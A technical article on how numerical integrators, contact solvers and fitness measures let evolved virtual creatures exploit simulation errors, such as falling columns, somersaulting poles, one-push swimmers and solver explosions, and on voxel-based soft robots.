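Current robotics software mostly discourages the use of explicit Euler. MuJoCo doesn't offer it, and featherstone recommends it only for debugging. *Mechanical Models II*, part of the guide to the biomechanics simulator ArtiSynth, lists it but warns that it is unstable for stiff systems. The robotics engine DART uses semi-implicit Euler by default, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*.

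MuJoCo has five integrators, and the differences between them matter for creatures:

- *Euler* is semi-implicit and treats only joint damping implicitly. Water drag on a fin remains explicit, so the drag leak is still possible.
- *Implicitfast*, which the developers recommend for most models, also treats drag implicitly. It leaves out how some rotational forces change with speed, because this is expensive to compute.
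- *Implicit* includes those changes too, at a higher cost.
- *Discrete*, added in September 2026, also accounts for how forces change with position. This keeps stiff springs stable at steps far beyond the usual limit, in return for some extra damping.
- *RK4* is fourth-order Runge-Kutta.

The example pendulum diverges quickly under Euler and implicitfast, loses energy under implicit, and conserves energy well under RK4. Implicitfast, the recommended setting, may therefore be unsafe for a many-jointed creature that swings its limbs fast with little damping. The choice of integrator also matters to users of the current Newton engine, which can run a version of MuJoCo as one of its solvers, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*.

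Developers of mature engines still find errors of this kind. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) records one that took three releases to fix. In April the developers added a midpoint method for the rotation of free bodies, which are single objects with no joints attached. Without outside forces, the method conserved a spinning body's energy almost perfectly. But it treated outside forces as constant during each step, which added energy when the body touched something or moved through a fluid. In May the developers switched the method off in fluids. In July they replaced it with one that works in fluids and contacts and no longer adds energy, but slightly damps tumbling. The damping per step grows with the square of the step length times the spin rate, much like the loss in implicit Euler.

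The midpoint method applied only to free bodies, so a jointed creature would not have triggered this leak. A single-block creature could have, and so could a loose object that creatures push or throw.

Figures for energy drift are harder to find than descriptions of it. MuJoCo's developers report that the pendulum diverges or conserves energy but give no rate, and Featherstone's guide uses labels such as "bounded oscillation" and "dissipative". A researcher can get a more useful number by switching off the muscles and damping on the lightest limb the genotype allows, letting it swing on its joint spring, and plotting the total energy over time.

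### Paying for shorter steps

MuJoCo's developers call the time step perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust. A shorter step reduces every error described here, but how much it helps depends on the integrator. At w = 10, explicit Euler with 0.01-second steps multiplies a spring's energy about 21,000-fold in a ten-second trial. Keeping the gain below 1 per cent requires steps of about a hundred-thousandth of a second, or a million steps per trial instead of a thousand. Semi-implicit Euler keeps the energy error within 5 per cent with the original thousand steps. With Runge-Kutta, halving the step cuts the spring's energy error about 32-fold. It is therefore usually better to try changing the integrator before shortening the step.

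When bodies evolve, the right time step depends on the most extreme body the genotype can produce. Suppose the lightest part weighs 10 grams and the stiffest spring is 100 newtons per metre, so the highest frequency is 100 radians per second. Semi-implicit Euler is stable up to 20 milliseconds, but keeping the energy within about 5 per cent requires steps of 1 millisecond, or 10,000 steps in ten seconds. If the genotype also allows parts of a tenth of a gram, the frequency rises to 1,000 radians per second and the same accuracy requires 100,000 steps. With a fixed step, the simulator must take that many steps for every creature, including those with no small parts. Setting a lower limit on mass takes much less computation, as long as the experimenter doesn't need tiny limbs. Swimmers also need a lower limit on thickness, unless the integrator treats drag implicitly.

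Some soft-body simulators choose the step from the properties of each body, which saves computing, but evolving creatures can exploit that rule too. Arnold concluded that more complex bodies need more accurate physics, but few researchers have the computing power to simulate a whole population with a step short enough to rule out every integration error. They can rerun the champion with such a step, since that takes only one more trial.

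## Simulating contacts and joints: how error correction becomes a push

Bodies can sink into each other between one contact check and the next, even with a better integrator. According to ODE's manual, the engine can take several steps to push them apart, and this sometimes makes them seem to bounce even when the user has set their bounciness to zero.

Both that push and the pull that brings a separated joint back together can give a creature energy its muscles didn't supply. How much the creature gains depends on how the engine calculates the correction. Boeing distinguishes engines that insert temporary springs, engines that apply sudden impulses, and engines that solve equations for the contact forces. Some engines combine these methods.

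### Temporary springs

In the *penalty method*, the engine puts a spring between two overlapping bodies and removes it when they separate. Sims used such springs for slow collisions. Sanders (2000), in *Evolving Locomotion Controllers for Virtual Creatures*, used them to model the ground under creatures made of point masses and springs. The ground pushed each mass out with a force proportional to how deep the mass had sunk, and damped its motion only while it was sinking.

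When a real object lands on a spring, it slows down as the spring compresses, so the spring stores only energy that the object has lost. In a simulation, the object can move through the first part of the compression between time steps without slowing down. With a time step of 0.02 seconds, a 1-kilogram part moving at 1 metre per second can be up to 2 centimetres inside the floor when the engine first detects the contact. The part still has all 0.5 joules of its kinetic energy, but a floor spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre now stores another ½ × 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.2 joules that didn't come from the part.

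If the integrator followed the spring exactly from then on, the part would leave the floor with all 0.7 joules, at 1.18 metres per second. Explicit Euler adds its own error at every step and throws the part out at about 2.7 metres per second, with seven times the energy it arrived with. Semi-implicit Euler's error happens to cancel most of the free compression, so the part leaves at between 0.98 and 1.02 metres per second, depending on how deep it was when the engine first detected it.

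Creatures can exploit even semi-implicit integration, since a well-timed landing gains about 4 per cent in energy and a badly timed one loses about as much. If a creature's stride lasts a whole number of time steps, its foot can land at the favourable point in the time step on every stride. Damping like Sanders's would remove this gain if it took out more energy as the foot pressed into the ground than the free compression added.

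The ratio of free energy to kinetic energy is at most kh²/m, where k is the stiffness of the floor spring, h the time step and m the mass of the part. This limit does not depend on speed, but it rises as mass falls. For a 100-gram part, the same spring can hold 0.2 joules when the part has only 0.05 joules of kinetic energy, so light feet can gain more relative to their kinetic energy. A softer floor reduces the free energy, but a 10-kilogram creature standing on one point would sink almost 10 centimetres into a floor with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. Boeing notes that the stability of penalty methods depends heavily on choosing such constants well.

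### Sudden impulses

An impulse-based engine changes the velocities of colliding bodies instantly. It calculates an impulse just large enough to stop them from moving into each other, plus some rebound if the material is bouncy. It holds joints together with similar impulses, which correct the relative velocity of the two sides. Boeing describes this approach as fast and simple but poor at handling bodies that rest on each other.

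A single collision cannot add energy if the impulses on the two bodies are equal and opposite and the bodies separate no faster than they approached. The impulses may not have been equal and opposite for the corner-collision jumpers of 1994.

A program can also push too hard on a foot that touches the floor at several points. Suppose a 1-kilogram foot that cannot tilt lands on two points at 1 metre per second. An impulse of 1 newton-second at either point would stop it. If the program calculates both impulses before applying either, the foot receives 2 newton-seconds and rebounds at 1 metre per second, even though the floor has no bounce. With four points, it rebounds at 3 metres per second, with nine times its original energy. Programs usually avoid this by handling contacts one after another, so the foot is already at rest when they calculate the second impulse.

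Impulses stop bodies from sinking further into each other but don't remove the existing overlap. An engine can remove it by moving the bodies apart, which adds no speed but can add height. If a toe pokes 2 centimetres into the side of a block near its top edge, the shortest way out may be upwards. Lifting a 1-kilogram part by 2 centimetres takes about 0.2 joules, which the creature gains without doing any work.

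### Constraint solvers and Baumgarte stabilisation

A constraint solver adjusts the velocities of all the parts so that the two sides of a joint move together and touching bodies stop approaching each other. This doesn't fix positions that are already wrong, so small errors accumulate and, without correction, the joints slowly drift apart.

*Baumgarte stabilisation*, which J. Baumgarte published in 1972, corrects the drift by including the position error in the condition on velocity. Instead of merely requiring two overlapping bodies to stop approaching, the solver requires them to separate at

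correcting speed = ERP × depth / time step

where ERP, the *error-reduction parameter*, is the fraction of the error that the engine tries to remove in one step. ODE's default is 0.2, and its manual recommends values from 0.1 to 0.8. A value of 1 should in theory remove the whole error at once, but the engine's other approximations prevent this and the simulation can become unstable.

Miconi and Channon, in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, rebuilt Sims's system with simpler neurons and used an ERP of 0.015 with a step of 0.01 seconds. They list the ERP value without explaining it. At that step, a 2-centimetre overlap produces a correcting speed of 0.4 metres per second with ODE's default ERP of 0.2, but only 0.03 with their setting. The kinetic energy of a 1-kilogram part moving at that speed falls from 0.08 joules to 0.00045, nearly 180 times less. However,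 such a low setting corrects errors slowly. About half of an error is gone after three steps with the default, but only after 46 steps, or almost half a second, with an ERP of 0.015.

Landing hard is a poor way to exploit this correction. The depth after a landing is at most the landing speed times the time step, so the correcting speed is at most the ERP times the landing speed. A 1-kilogram foot that lands at 1 metre per second loses its 0.5 joules of kinetic energy when the solver stops it, and with an ERP of 0.2 the correction returns at most 0.02 joules.

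To benefit from the push, a creature needs a deep overlap that takes little energy to create. It might squeeze two limbs together harder than the solver can resist, or start the trial with its parts already overlapping. Speed doesn't limit the depth of these overlaps, and shortening the time step makes the push stronger. With an ERP of 0.2, the 2-centimetre overlap produces 0.4 metres per second at a step of 0.01 seconds, but 4 metres per second at 0.001. Shorter steps usually make a simulation safer, but here they don't. In *Calculating proper ERP and CFM values for your simulation*, Bullet engine user benelot had learned from others that anyone who shortens the step that much probably has to readjust these parameters to keep the simulation from exploding.

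Gravity counteracts the weaker pushes from the floor. With ODE's default ERP and a step of 0.01 seconds, a single part has to overlap the floor by about 4 centimetres at the start to still be moving upward when it leaves the floor. A part that starts with a shallower overlap rises to the surface and stops. No comparable force counteracts a sideways push, or any push in a swimming trial without gravity.

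ODE has a second parameter, *constraint force mixing* or CFM, which lets a contact or joint give way under force. Together, ERP and CFM act like a spring of stiffness ERP/(h × CFM) with a damper of strength (1 − ERP)/CFM. Miconi and Channon used a CFM of 0.01. If their engine applies the same formulas, each contact in their world acted like a spring of 150 newtons per metre with a damper of 98.5 newton-seconds per metre. That is about four times the damping needed to keep a 1-kilogram part from bouncing, so the floor would have yielded slowly, like thick mud.

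The stiffness formula also explains why ODE's manual warns against changing the step length during a simulation. A resting body sinks until the spring carries its weight. Halving the step then doubles the spring's stiffness, which pushes the body up. The manual warns that such a body will jitter and may gain energy. An adaptive integrator can therefore reduce the error in a limb's swing but introduce a new one at its foot, unless the engine adjusts its contact settings to match.

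Engines can limit the push. ODE lets users cap the correcting speed at contacts to stop deeply embedded objects from popping out, but it sets no cap by default. *Integration parameters*, a page in the documentation of the current engine Rapier, describes a solver that makes two passes within each part of a step, the first with position correction and the second without it. The first pass can move the bodies apart, and the second removes the extra speed before the creature can use it.

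Contacts can also give a creature unrealistic grip. ODE's default friction model caps friction at a fixed force, however hard the foot presses on the floor. A foot that barely touches the ground can then pull as hard as one that carries the whole body, whereas a real foot would slip. ODE has another model in which grip increases with pressure, but the user has to switch it on.

### Bodies that exploded

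Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* gives the most detailed account of solver failures in a creature experiment. They rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 while working for MathEngine, a company that sold a physics engine with a constraint solver that used Baumgarte stabilisation.

Their creatures were made of cylinders with rounded ends, which require less computation for collision detection than blocks do. As in Sims's experiments, a population usually had 300 creatures and evolved for 50 to 100 generations. A run took four to eight hours on one ordinary PC. Trials lasted 10 to 50 simulated seconds, generally with a time step of 0.05 seconds. That is a long step for a fast limb, since a tip moving at 2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between updates.

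The controller set a target angle for each joint, and the joint applied a torque towards it. Taylor and Massey tried to limit these forces, but creatures still sometimes evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that time step. Errors accumulated until the solver failed to converge, meaning it couldn't find forces that satisfied all the joints and contacts. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew apart in random directions.

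They added two checks. MathEngine's software issued warnings when such a failure was close, so they counted the warnings for each creature and ended the trial when the count passed a threshold. Throughout each trial, they also looked for excessive speeds and other signs of an explosion, and stopped the trial immediately if they found any.

Taylor and Massey treat the explosions as a stability problem and don't report any creature that won by exploding. Without the checks, though, an exploding creature could have scored well, because their simplest fitness measure was the distance moved by the centre of mass. Wrong velocities can move a creature's centre of mass, which real forces between its parts can't do. The speed check may therefore have discarded trials that would otherwise have ranked near the top, as well as saving computing time.

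Neither check would catch a creature whose repeatable errors were small enough to stay below both thresholds. Taylor and Massey describe evidence that selection can preserve such errors. Thomas Ray used the same engine but chose each generation's parents by eye instead of using a fitness measure. He picked some creatures whose parts flew apart and then returned to their proper places, but rejected those that never recovered. This was not an exploit, because Ray liked the effect, but a program that selected for distance could preserve the same kind of error if it moved the creature forward.

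According to ODE's manual, users can ignore one of the solver's warnings, which usually appears when one object rams another too hard, because the simulation won't crash. This is sensible advice for a game, but in an evolutionary run the trials that produce warnings may be the ones with the highest scores.

Sims's creatures could not have come apart at the joints in this way. According to Taylor and Massey, his program used a method by the roboticist Roy Featherstone that describes a body by its joint angles, so the two sides of a joint have no separate positions that could drift apart. Constraint solvers can potentially handle harder cases, such as many simultaneous contacts or limbs that form a closed loop. In return, they have to keep correcting the joints, and ODE's manual lists several conditions that make this harder:

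- A joint connects a very light part to a very heavy one, as in a whip.
- Two constraints do the same job and work against each other. The resulting forces can overwhelm the normal ones and make a body fly around regardless of gravity.
- Several legs stand on the ground at once, or the motors are very strong. Both can reduce the accuracy of ODE's faster solver, which by default stops after 20 rounds of approximation.

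An engineer who designs one robot can avoid most of these conditions. An evolving population will produce them unless the experimenter restricts the genotype.

Having the solver compute the muscle forces also helps. Later versions of MathEngine's software let the user request a relative speed at a joint, which the solver provides as long as the necessary force stays below a limit. Miconi and Channon's joints worked this way, with a maximum speed of 4 radians per second. ODE's manual also recommends powered joints over forces that the user applies directly.

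Taylor and Massey found that later engines were more stable, but every engine they tried still had weaknesses, and they expected any experiment of this kind to need checks like theirs. Boeing's 2009 tests support their conclusions, since none of the thirteen engines performed adequately in every respect.

### Errors that raised fitness on later platforms

An explosion that ends a trial wastes computing time, but a behavior that exploits an error to raise fitness can take over the population. This happened in *NERO*, a video game in which players train teams of robots by evolving their controllers. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around obstacles, but the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls. Lehman and colleagues, who include the story in their collection, attribute the wiggle to an apparently little-known bug in Torque, the game's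 engine, which the *NERO* team had to work around. Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018) reprints the story.

The account doesn't identify which calculation was wrong. An engine that moves overlapping bodies apart by the shortest route could lift a robot this way, but so could other bugs. The trick evolved consistently, so it was probably easy to reach through small changes to a controller.

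University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a more recent case. A supervisor had asked a student to evolve virtual robots with a standard genetic algorithm before trying a more elaborate one. The best fitness rose over the generations and then levelled off, as it does in a successful run. But a video showed the champion flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation. The bug may or may not have involved contacts.

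In other reports, it is harder to tell whether the simulated contacts are at fault. *Exercise Sheet 2 Instructions*, from a course at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, has students evolve a controller for a starfish-shaped robot and warns that early solutions often vibrate across the floor. It notes that real motors may not be able to reverse so quickly, and suggests limiting how many times per second a simulated motor can change direction. Real machines can move by vibrating, so the contacts may have been accurate enough and only the motors unrealistic.

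Miconi and Channon's "bouncers" raise a similar question. These creatures moved one or more joints back and forth very quickly and used the momentum to jump forward. Miconi and Channon count them as successes and report that the best ones completed exactly one cycle of movement per jump. The floor probably supplied little of the energy, because the contacts were so heavily damped and the ERP was so low, but Miconi and Channon don't report measuring it.

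In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami used ODE to evolve creatures that throw a block as far as possible. They limited each hinge to one direction of movement to keep the simulation stable, and they report no exploits. One of their more effective creatures sped the block up by hitting it twice with a broad bat. They present this as a throwing technique, which it may well be.

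Contact errors can, however, raise scores unusually easily in throwing, because the block is a separate object and any extra speed from the bat counts directly towards the score. When an engine pushes two limbs of one creature apart with equal and opposite forces, the creature still needs the floor or water to turn that energy into travel. Replaying the double hit in a different engine would help to show whether the extra speed depends on how ODE handles contacts. Chaumont and colleagues built their program so that users could swap engines, but they don't report making this comparison. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, by Erez, Tassa and Todorov, presents a framework that allows such comparisons by running the same model in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX.

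## Writing the fitness measure: falling over, unfolding and standing tall

A tall creature that tips over falls in much the same way in every physics engine, so comparing engines won't expose the exploit. Before a run, researchers can use simple arithmetic to work out how much a fall would add to a creature's score under a given fitness measure.

### What a fall is worth

Picture a rigid column of height H on a floor rough enough to hold its foot in place. Its centre of mass is halfway up. Once the column has tipped over and lies flat, the centre of mass is H/2 to the side of where it began. Over a trial of T seconds, this gives

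average speed = H / (2T)

A 10-metre column therefore averages 0.5 metres per second in a 10-second trial without any controller. From a lean of 5 degrees, it hits the floor in about three seconds. A crawler one metre long moving at 0.2 metres per second covers 2 metres in the same trial, while the column covers 5, so the program breeds from the column.

The column can also improve more easily than the crawler. Every extra metre of height adds 0.05 metres per second to its score, and a single mutation can add that metre by lengthening a block. A faster crawl usually takes changes to both the limbs and the controller.

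Longer trials and shorter columns both reduce the value of a fall, shown here in metres per second:

| Height of column | 10-second trial | 50-second trial | 100-second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 m | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 m | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The crawler overtakes the 10-metre column after 25 seconds, but it would need 50 seconds to overtake a 20-metre column. A longer trial only raises the height a creature needs to win by falling, so it works best when combined with a height limit.

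That limit has to apply to the whole body. Taylor and Massey allowed their creatures at most 4 to 10 parts, depending on the run, but ten one-metre parts can still make a 10-metre column. A strict height limit also excludes long-legged walkers that the experimenter might have liked. Dividing the distance by the creature's height is less restrictive. Every column then scores one half, whatever its height, and the crawler scores 2 after ten seconds. But this favours small bodies, which often gain the most from a simulator's errors.

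Sims's settling period cancels this reward unless the column has a foot wide enough to keep it standing. If the 10-metre column's foot is one metre wide, a muscle can tip it over the edge by raising the centre of mass only 2.5 centimetres, from 5 metres to 5.025. The centre of mass then travels 5.5 metres sideways, slightly further than in the free fall.

### Which point to track

The results of Peter Krcah's jumping experiments depended heavily on which point the program tracked. Lehman and colleagues, including Krcah, report that he first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of mass reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved.

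A tower can outscore a jumper without moving. If a 15-centimetre jumper's weight is evenly spread, its centre of mass starts at 7.5 centimetres and peaks at about 14.5. A tower 29 centimetres tall gets the same score, and a one-metre tower gets more than three times as much.

Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. A tower's lowest block stays on the floor, so standing tall no longer raised the score. To Krcah's surprise, some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

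The top-heavy shape suits this trick because most of the weight is in the head, so the light pole swings around it and the foot can end up almost a pole's length above the floor. The foot is light enough that lifting it takes little energy, which the falling head can supply. As with the falling column, evolution can raise the score just by making the creature taller.

Sims's jumping measure tracked the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment. It would have given the upside-down creature nothing for its raised foot, because its head was then the lowest part. But a creature with a heavy body and long, light legs could still score by pulling up its legs quickly, without pushing off. The body falls only about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so if the legs shorten by half a metre in that time, the creature's lowest part is 45 centimetres off the floor.

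A program could avoid all of these exploits by measuring how far the centre of mass rises after the last part leaves the ground. A tower never leaves the ground, the pole creature's weight moves downwards, and tucking in the legs doesn't raise the centre of mass. A creature that starts in a crouch and stands up also scores nothing. But the measure depends on how the simulator handles contact, so a faulty push from the floor would count as a jump.

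Krcah's thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), focuses on improving the search algorithm rather than the fitness measure. It presents Hierarchical NEAT, which starts with minimal bodies, lets them grow, and sorts creatures into species to protect new designs from established ones. The algorithm significantly improved evolution on every task tested. But a better search algorithm does not protect against a bad measure, and it may find the loophole sooner. Anyone comparing algorithms by score alone would count a tenfold gain from somersaulting as a success.

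Even when distance is measured from the centre of mass, a creature can score well without travelling. Some of Taylor and Massey's creatures folded themselves up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass and raised their fitness. If ten half-metre parts lie folded side by side on the floor, like a carpenter's rule, and the first stays put while the others swing out into a straight line, the centre of mass moves 2.25 metres. Neither a height limit nor a settling period would prevent this, because the folded creature already lies flat.

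Taylor and Massey tried several alternatives, including one that scored the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least. Under this measure, the carpenter's rule scores zero. A falling column of ten one-metre blocks scores only half a metre, because that is how far the centre of its bottom block moves. But a column made of a single 10-metre block still scores 5 metres, because its only part moves that far. The measure also fails to reward early progress, since a creature that has learned to pull most of its body forward scores zero if one part stays behind. Taylor and Massey don't report how well it worked.

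Experimenters can also track a second point to encourage a particular posture. In *Emergent Morphology*, Jeffrey Ventrella added three terms for the head to a locomotion score: a reward for its average height, a penalty for the length of the path it traced, and a penalty for hitting the ground. Rewarding head height produced more upright creatures, some of them vaguely human. They also had a large, kangaroo-like tail, which they used as the third leg of a tripod as they walked slowly along. The tail was a reasonable solution because they had no senses to help them correct their balance, which made walking on two legs for long nearly impossible.

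According to *Emergent Morphology*, the penalties needed fine tuning. For example, a creature that travels 5 metres moves its head about 5 metres even with a perfectly smooth gait. If it gains one point per metre travelled and loses one per metre of head movement, it scores zero, the same as a creature that stands still. With a penalty of half a point per metre, it scores 2.5, while a creature that travels the same distance but bobs its head along a 9-metre path scores 0.5. If the weight of the height reward is too large, a motionless creature with a high head outscores a walker.

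In a course project, *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, Riley (2015) tried to measure how the height of the tracked point affects evolved walking. A two-legged figure earned fitness for the distance between the tracked point and the start, and Riley placed that point at seven heights from the feet to the top of the head. A fall earns more fitness when the point is higher, so Riley expected higher points to produce worse walkers. The average best score was 0.73 with the point at the feet and 0.58 with it at the top, but it was 0.56 at a third of the height and 0.71 at three quarters. Riley concluded that the results didn't support the hypothesis. They are also weak evidence about physical falls, because the simulator had no gravity and just swung the tracked point forward by 89 degrees when a figure overstepped.

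Riley also points out that falling adds to the score of a creature that has already walked, so it can walk properly and then dive at the end of the trial. For a one-metre creature, the dive adds about half a metre, which matters only if the trial is short or the competition is close.

### Which direction to count

Taylor and Massey sometimes divided a trial into time slices and added up the distances, weighting some slices more than others. They then had to decide which directions should count. If movement in every direction counts equally, creatures can again score well by circling, which Sims had guarded against. A swimmer moving at half a metre per second around a circle one metre across scores 5 metres in ten seconds, though it is never more than a metre from its starting point.

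Miconi and Channon counted only the distance covered along one fixed axis, so a creature gains nothing by circling. However, a creature that moves in a straight line at 60 degrees to the axis gets credit for only half the distance it travels, and one that moves well in the opposite direction gets none. In a random first generation, about half of the creatures that can move at all will be heading the wrong way, and the program may discard a promising gait just because of its direction.

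Measuring the straight-line distance from the start, in any direction, avoids both problems. But it still rewards falling and unfolding, because both move the creature's weight in a straight line. A fixed axis doesn't prevent them either, since selection will favour columns that lean in the rewarded direction.

### Which part of the trial to count

Taylor and Massey's simplest fitness measure was the distance a creature's centre of mass moved. In water, it often selected creatures that gave one strong push, drifted and soon stopped. These "one push" creatures did better than most of the random ones, and once they had spread, many populations never evolved anything better.

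Suppose such a creature sets off at 2 metres per second and then drifts, with drag that grows with the square of its speed and halves that speed in the first half-second. It covers 3 metres in ten seconds, but only 4.6 in fifty. A steady swimmer at 0.2 metres per second covers 2 metres in ten seconds and 10 in fifty. The drifter therefore wins a 10-second trial, although the swimmer would overtake it after about 18 seconds.

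Sims addressed this by giving extra weight to speed near the end. In the example, the drifter covers 0.21 metres in the last two seconds and the swimmer covers 0.40, so the swimmer wins if the program counts only those two seconds. Tripling their weight isn't enough, because the drifter still leads by 3.5 to 2.8. The last two seconds have to count about six and a half times as much as the rest for the swimmer to win.

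Taylor and Massey found that this kind of weighting helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often. The weighting can only favour steady swimmers that already exist. The first generations may have none, and a drifter that covers 0.21 metres at the end still outranks creatures that don't move. To swim steadily, its descendants need a controller that repeats the push, and Taylor and Massey suspected that no easy series of mutations produced one. Their program could generate more oscillators in the first random controllers, which makes repeated movement more likely from the start without changing the fitness measure.

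Their simplified water may have allowed a worse version of the same trick. The drag on each part depended only on its speed at right angles to its long axis. A straight creature gliding lengthwise would therefore meet no resistance and could coast for the entire trial after one push. No change to the measurement window would reveal this, so the experimenter would have to add drag along the axis. The drifters that Taylor and Massey describe slowed down, so they presumably had parts lying across the direction of travel.

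Late weighting also rewards creatures for waiting. If the creature in the example held back its push for eight seconds, it would cover 1.6 metres in the last two, four times as much as the swimmer. Taylor and Massey had a rule that would catch this, although they introduced it to save computing time. Their program stopped a trial if the creature hadn't moved after a third of the time, or if at half time it had covered less than a fifth of the total distance covered by the weakest survivor from the previous generation. The same rule can also eliminate good swimmers that start slowly.

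A program could instead divide the trial into two-second windows and score only the worst one. The drifter gets 0.21, the late pusher 0 and the steady swimmer 0.40. Leaving out the first window would give slow starters time to get going.

Miconi and Channon ignored the first eighth of each trial on land to penalise "trivial, inelegant behaviours", such as falling down and relying on body length for a good score. Each trial had 10,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, or 100 seconds, so measurement began after 12.5 seconds, when most tall creatures that were going to fall would have fallen.

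The delay also removes most of the reward for a single movement of the joints. In their system a joint can turn through 270 degrees at up to 4 radians per second, so a full sweep can take as little as 1.2 seconds. A creature whose joints just swing to their limits and stop will be lying still when measurement begins. But the motors can also run slowly, and a joint that turns at less than about 22 degrees per second may still be unfolding after 12.5 seconds. A column that waits 13 seconds before tipping itself over also gets full credit for its fall.

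The long trial makes such tricks much less effective. In the remaining 87.5 seconds, the crawler covers 17.5 metres at 0.2 metres per second, while a delayed fall from 10 metres still gains about 5 metres.

Miconi and Channon made 15 runs with populations of 500. The program picked three creatures at random and replaced the worst with a new one bred from the other two, or from the best alone. It did this 500,000 times per run. One run never produced any interesting behaviour. Another began to improve very late and was still clearly short of its potential when the experiment ended. The other 13 produced effective gaits and levelled off at different scores because their creatures moved in different ways.

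The runs typically began with a period of low scores, in which creatures moved their joints to the limits and then stopped. Scores rose quickly once the first creature with a repeating movement appeared. This is consistent with falls and single pushes scoring little, because even a clumsy repeated movement can then outrank them. It doesn't prove that ignoring the first eighth was responsible, since Miconi and Channon report no runs without that rule. They also used far more trials than Taylor and Massey, whose typical runs had at most 30,000.

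### How the creature starts

Sims's settling period and Miconi and Channon's delay both postpone the measurement. Settling leaves every creature more or less collapsed, but the muscles work normally during the delay, so a walker can reach a steady gait before the measurement begins. However, a creature that starts flat could also use the delay to stand up, then fall when the measurement begins.

The start of a trial can affect a creature's score even when movement during it isn't counted. Miconi and Channon removed neurons one at a time from one crawler's neural network. One neuron wasn't needed for crawling, but its connections steadied the creature at the start of the trial. An early stumble could presumably have spoiled the scored part.

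Before trials began, Taylor and Massey also discarded any creature whose controller had no connection to its joints, because such a controller could never produce movement. This check excludes a purely passive column, but a creature with a single connection, even a useless one, passes.

A stricter measure compares the creature's rear end at the finish with its front end at the start, so that it scores only for ground its whole body has cleared. A fallen column and the unfolded carpenter's rule each still have one end where they began, so neither scores. However, a 5-metre snake has to crawl 5 metres before it scores, which favours short bodies. Early in a run, when hardly any creature can travel its own length, nearly all of them would score zero and the program would have no basis for choosing among them. A tall creature that somersaults completely past its starting point would still score.

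### How long to run the trial

A fall, a push or an unfolding limb moves a creature a roughly fixed distance, while the distance it covers by walking or swimming grows in proportion to time. A steady mover will therefore score higher under almost any of these measures if the trial is long enough. Taylor and Massey thought that longer trials might have helped some of their populations evolve beyond creatures that moved with a single push, but they had to test hundreds of creatures in each of dozens of generations.

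Simulated time adds up quickly. Each of Miconi and Channon's runs simulated about 50 million seconds, or 19 months, at 100 seconds per trial. A run of 30,000 trials at Taylor and Massey's maximum of 50 seconds each would simulate about 17 days.

However long they made the trial, Taylor and Massey could never be sure that a creature would keep moving after it ended. Extending the trial for the champion alone takes little computation, but it happens after selection has finished.

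Longer trials also give creatures more time to exploit errors in the physics. A twitch that gains a little energy at every simulation step moves a creature further the longer the trial runs, just as walking does, so extra time doesn't reduce its advantage over walking. An experimenter who lengthens the trial to eliminate falling towers may find simulator exploits at the top of the ranking instead.

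Taylor and Massey believed that a sufficiently careful measure could presumably detect every unwanted behaviour, but they were uneasy about writing one. They had built the system to produce creatures from a high-level description of the task, and each added condition made the description longer and more specific. Simple measures sometimes worked, so they considered the goal partly fulfilled. But their own judgement also helped, because they often looked at a run after a few generations and continued it only if the creatures seemed interesting or unusual.

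## Soft and voxel-based creatures

Creatures made of rigid blocks bend only at their joints, but a voxel robot can stretch, sag and twist in every cell. Simulating this requires calculating hundreds of small springs, and stiff springs on light cells need very short time steps. One simulator saved computing time by giving some bodies longer time steps than others, and its creatures evolved to be smaller until they got the longest steps.

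### Masses, beams and muscles

*Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2012) describes VoxCAD, a free program for building and simulating voxel bodies. VoxCAD's physics engine, Voxelyze, became perhaps the best-known engine for simulating soft bodies, according to the review *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020).

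The engine treats each voxel as a point with mass and rotational inertia, and joins neighbouring points with elastic beams that resist stretching, bending, twisting and shear. At every step it adds up the forces on each voxel, then moves all the voxels at once. The integrator is semi-implicit Euler, because its equations use the new momentum to update the position, though Hiller and Lipson call it "double Euler".

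A beam's stiffness against stretching is k = E × l, where E is the stiffness of the material in pascals and l is the width of a voxel. For a beam joining two different materials, the engine uses 2E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂) for E. If one material is 100 times as stiff as the other, the beam between them is only about twice as stiff as a beam between two soft voxels.

A muscle voxel works by changing the rest length of the beams around it. When a beam's rest length grows beyond its current length, the beam pushes its two ends apart.

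Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, used VoxCAD to evolve walkers made of four materials. One swells and shrinks rhythmically by 20 per cent, and a second does the same in the opposite phase. The other two are passive, one soft like tissue and one stiffer, like bone. The creatures have no sensors or nervous system, so their shape and the arrangement of the materials determine how they move.

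Their genotype is a *compositional pattern-producing network*, which works as a formula for the body. The network takes each cell's three coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns five numbers. The first determines whether the cell contains anything, and the largest of the other four determines its material. The network's nodes apply simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve is symmetric about its peak, so it can produce matching left and right halves, and a sine wave can produce repeated parts. Neighbouring cells have similar coordinates, so they tend to get the same material and form patches of muscle that push together.

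For comparison, Cheney and colleagues also evolved lists that directly set five values for each cell, or 5,000 values for a 10 × 10 × 10 space. They ran each method 35 times, with 30 creatures and 1,000 generations per run. The networks produced much faster creatures. Bodies evolved from the lists were jumbled, their muscles often worked against each other, and they hardly improved over a run.

### How stiff and light cells limit the time step

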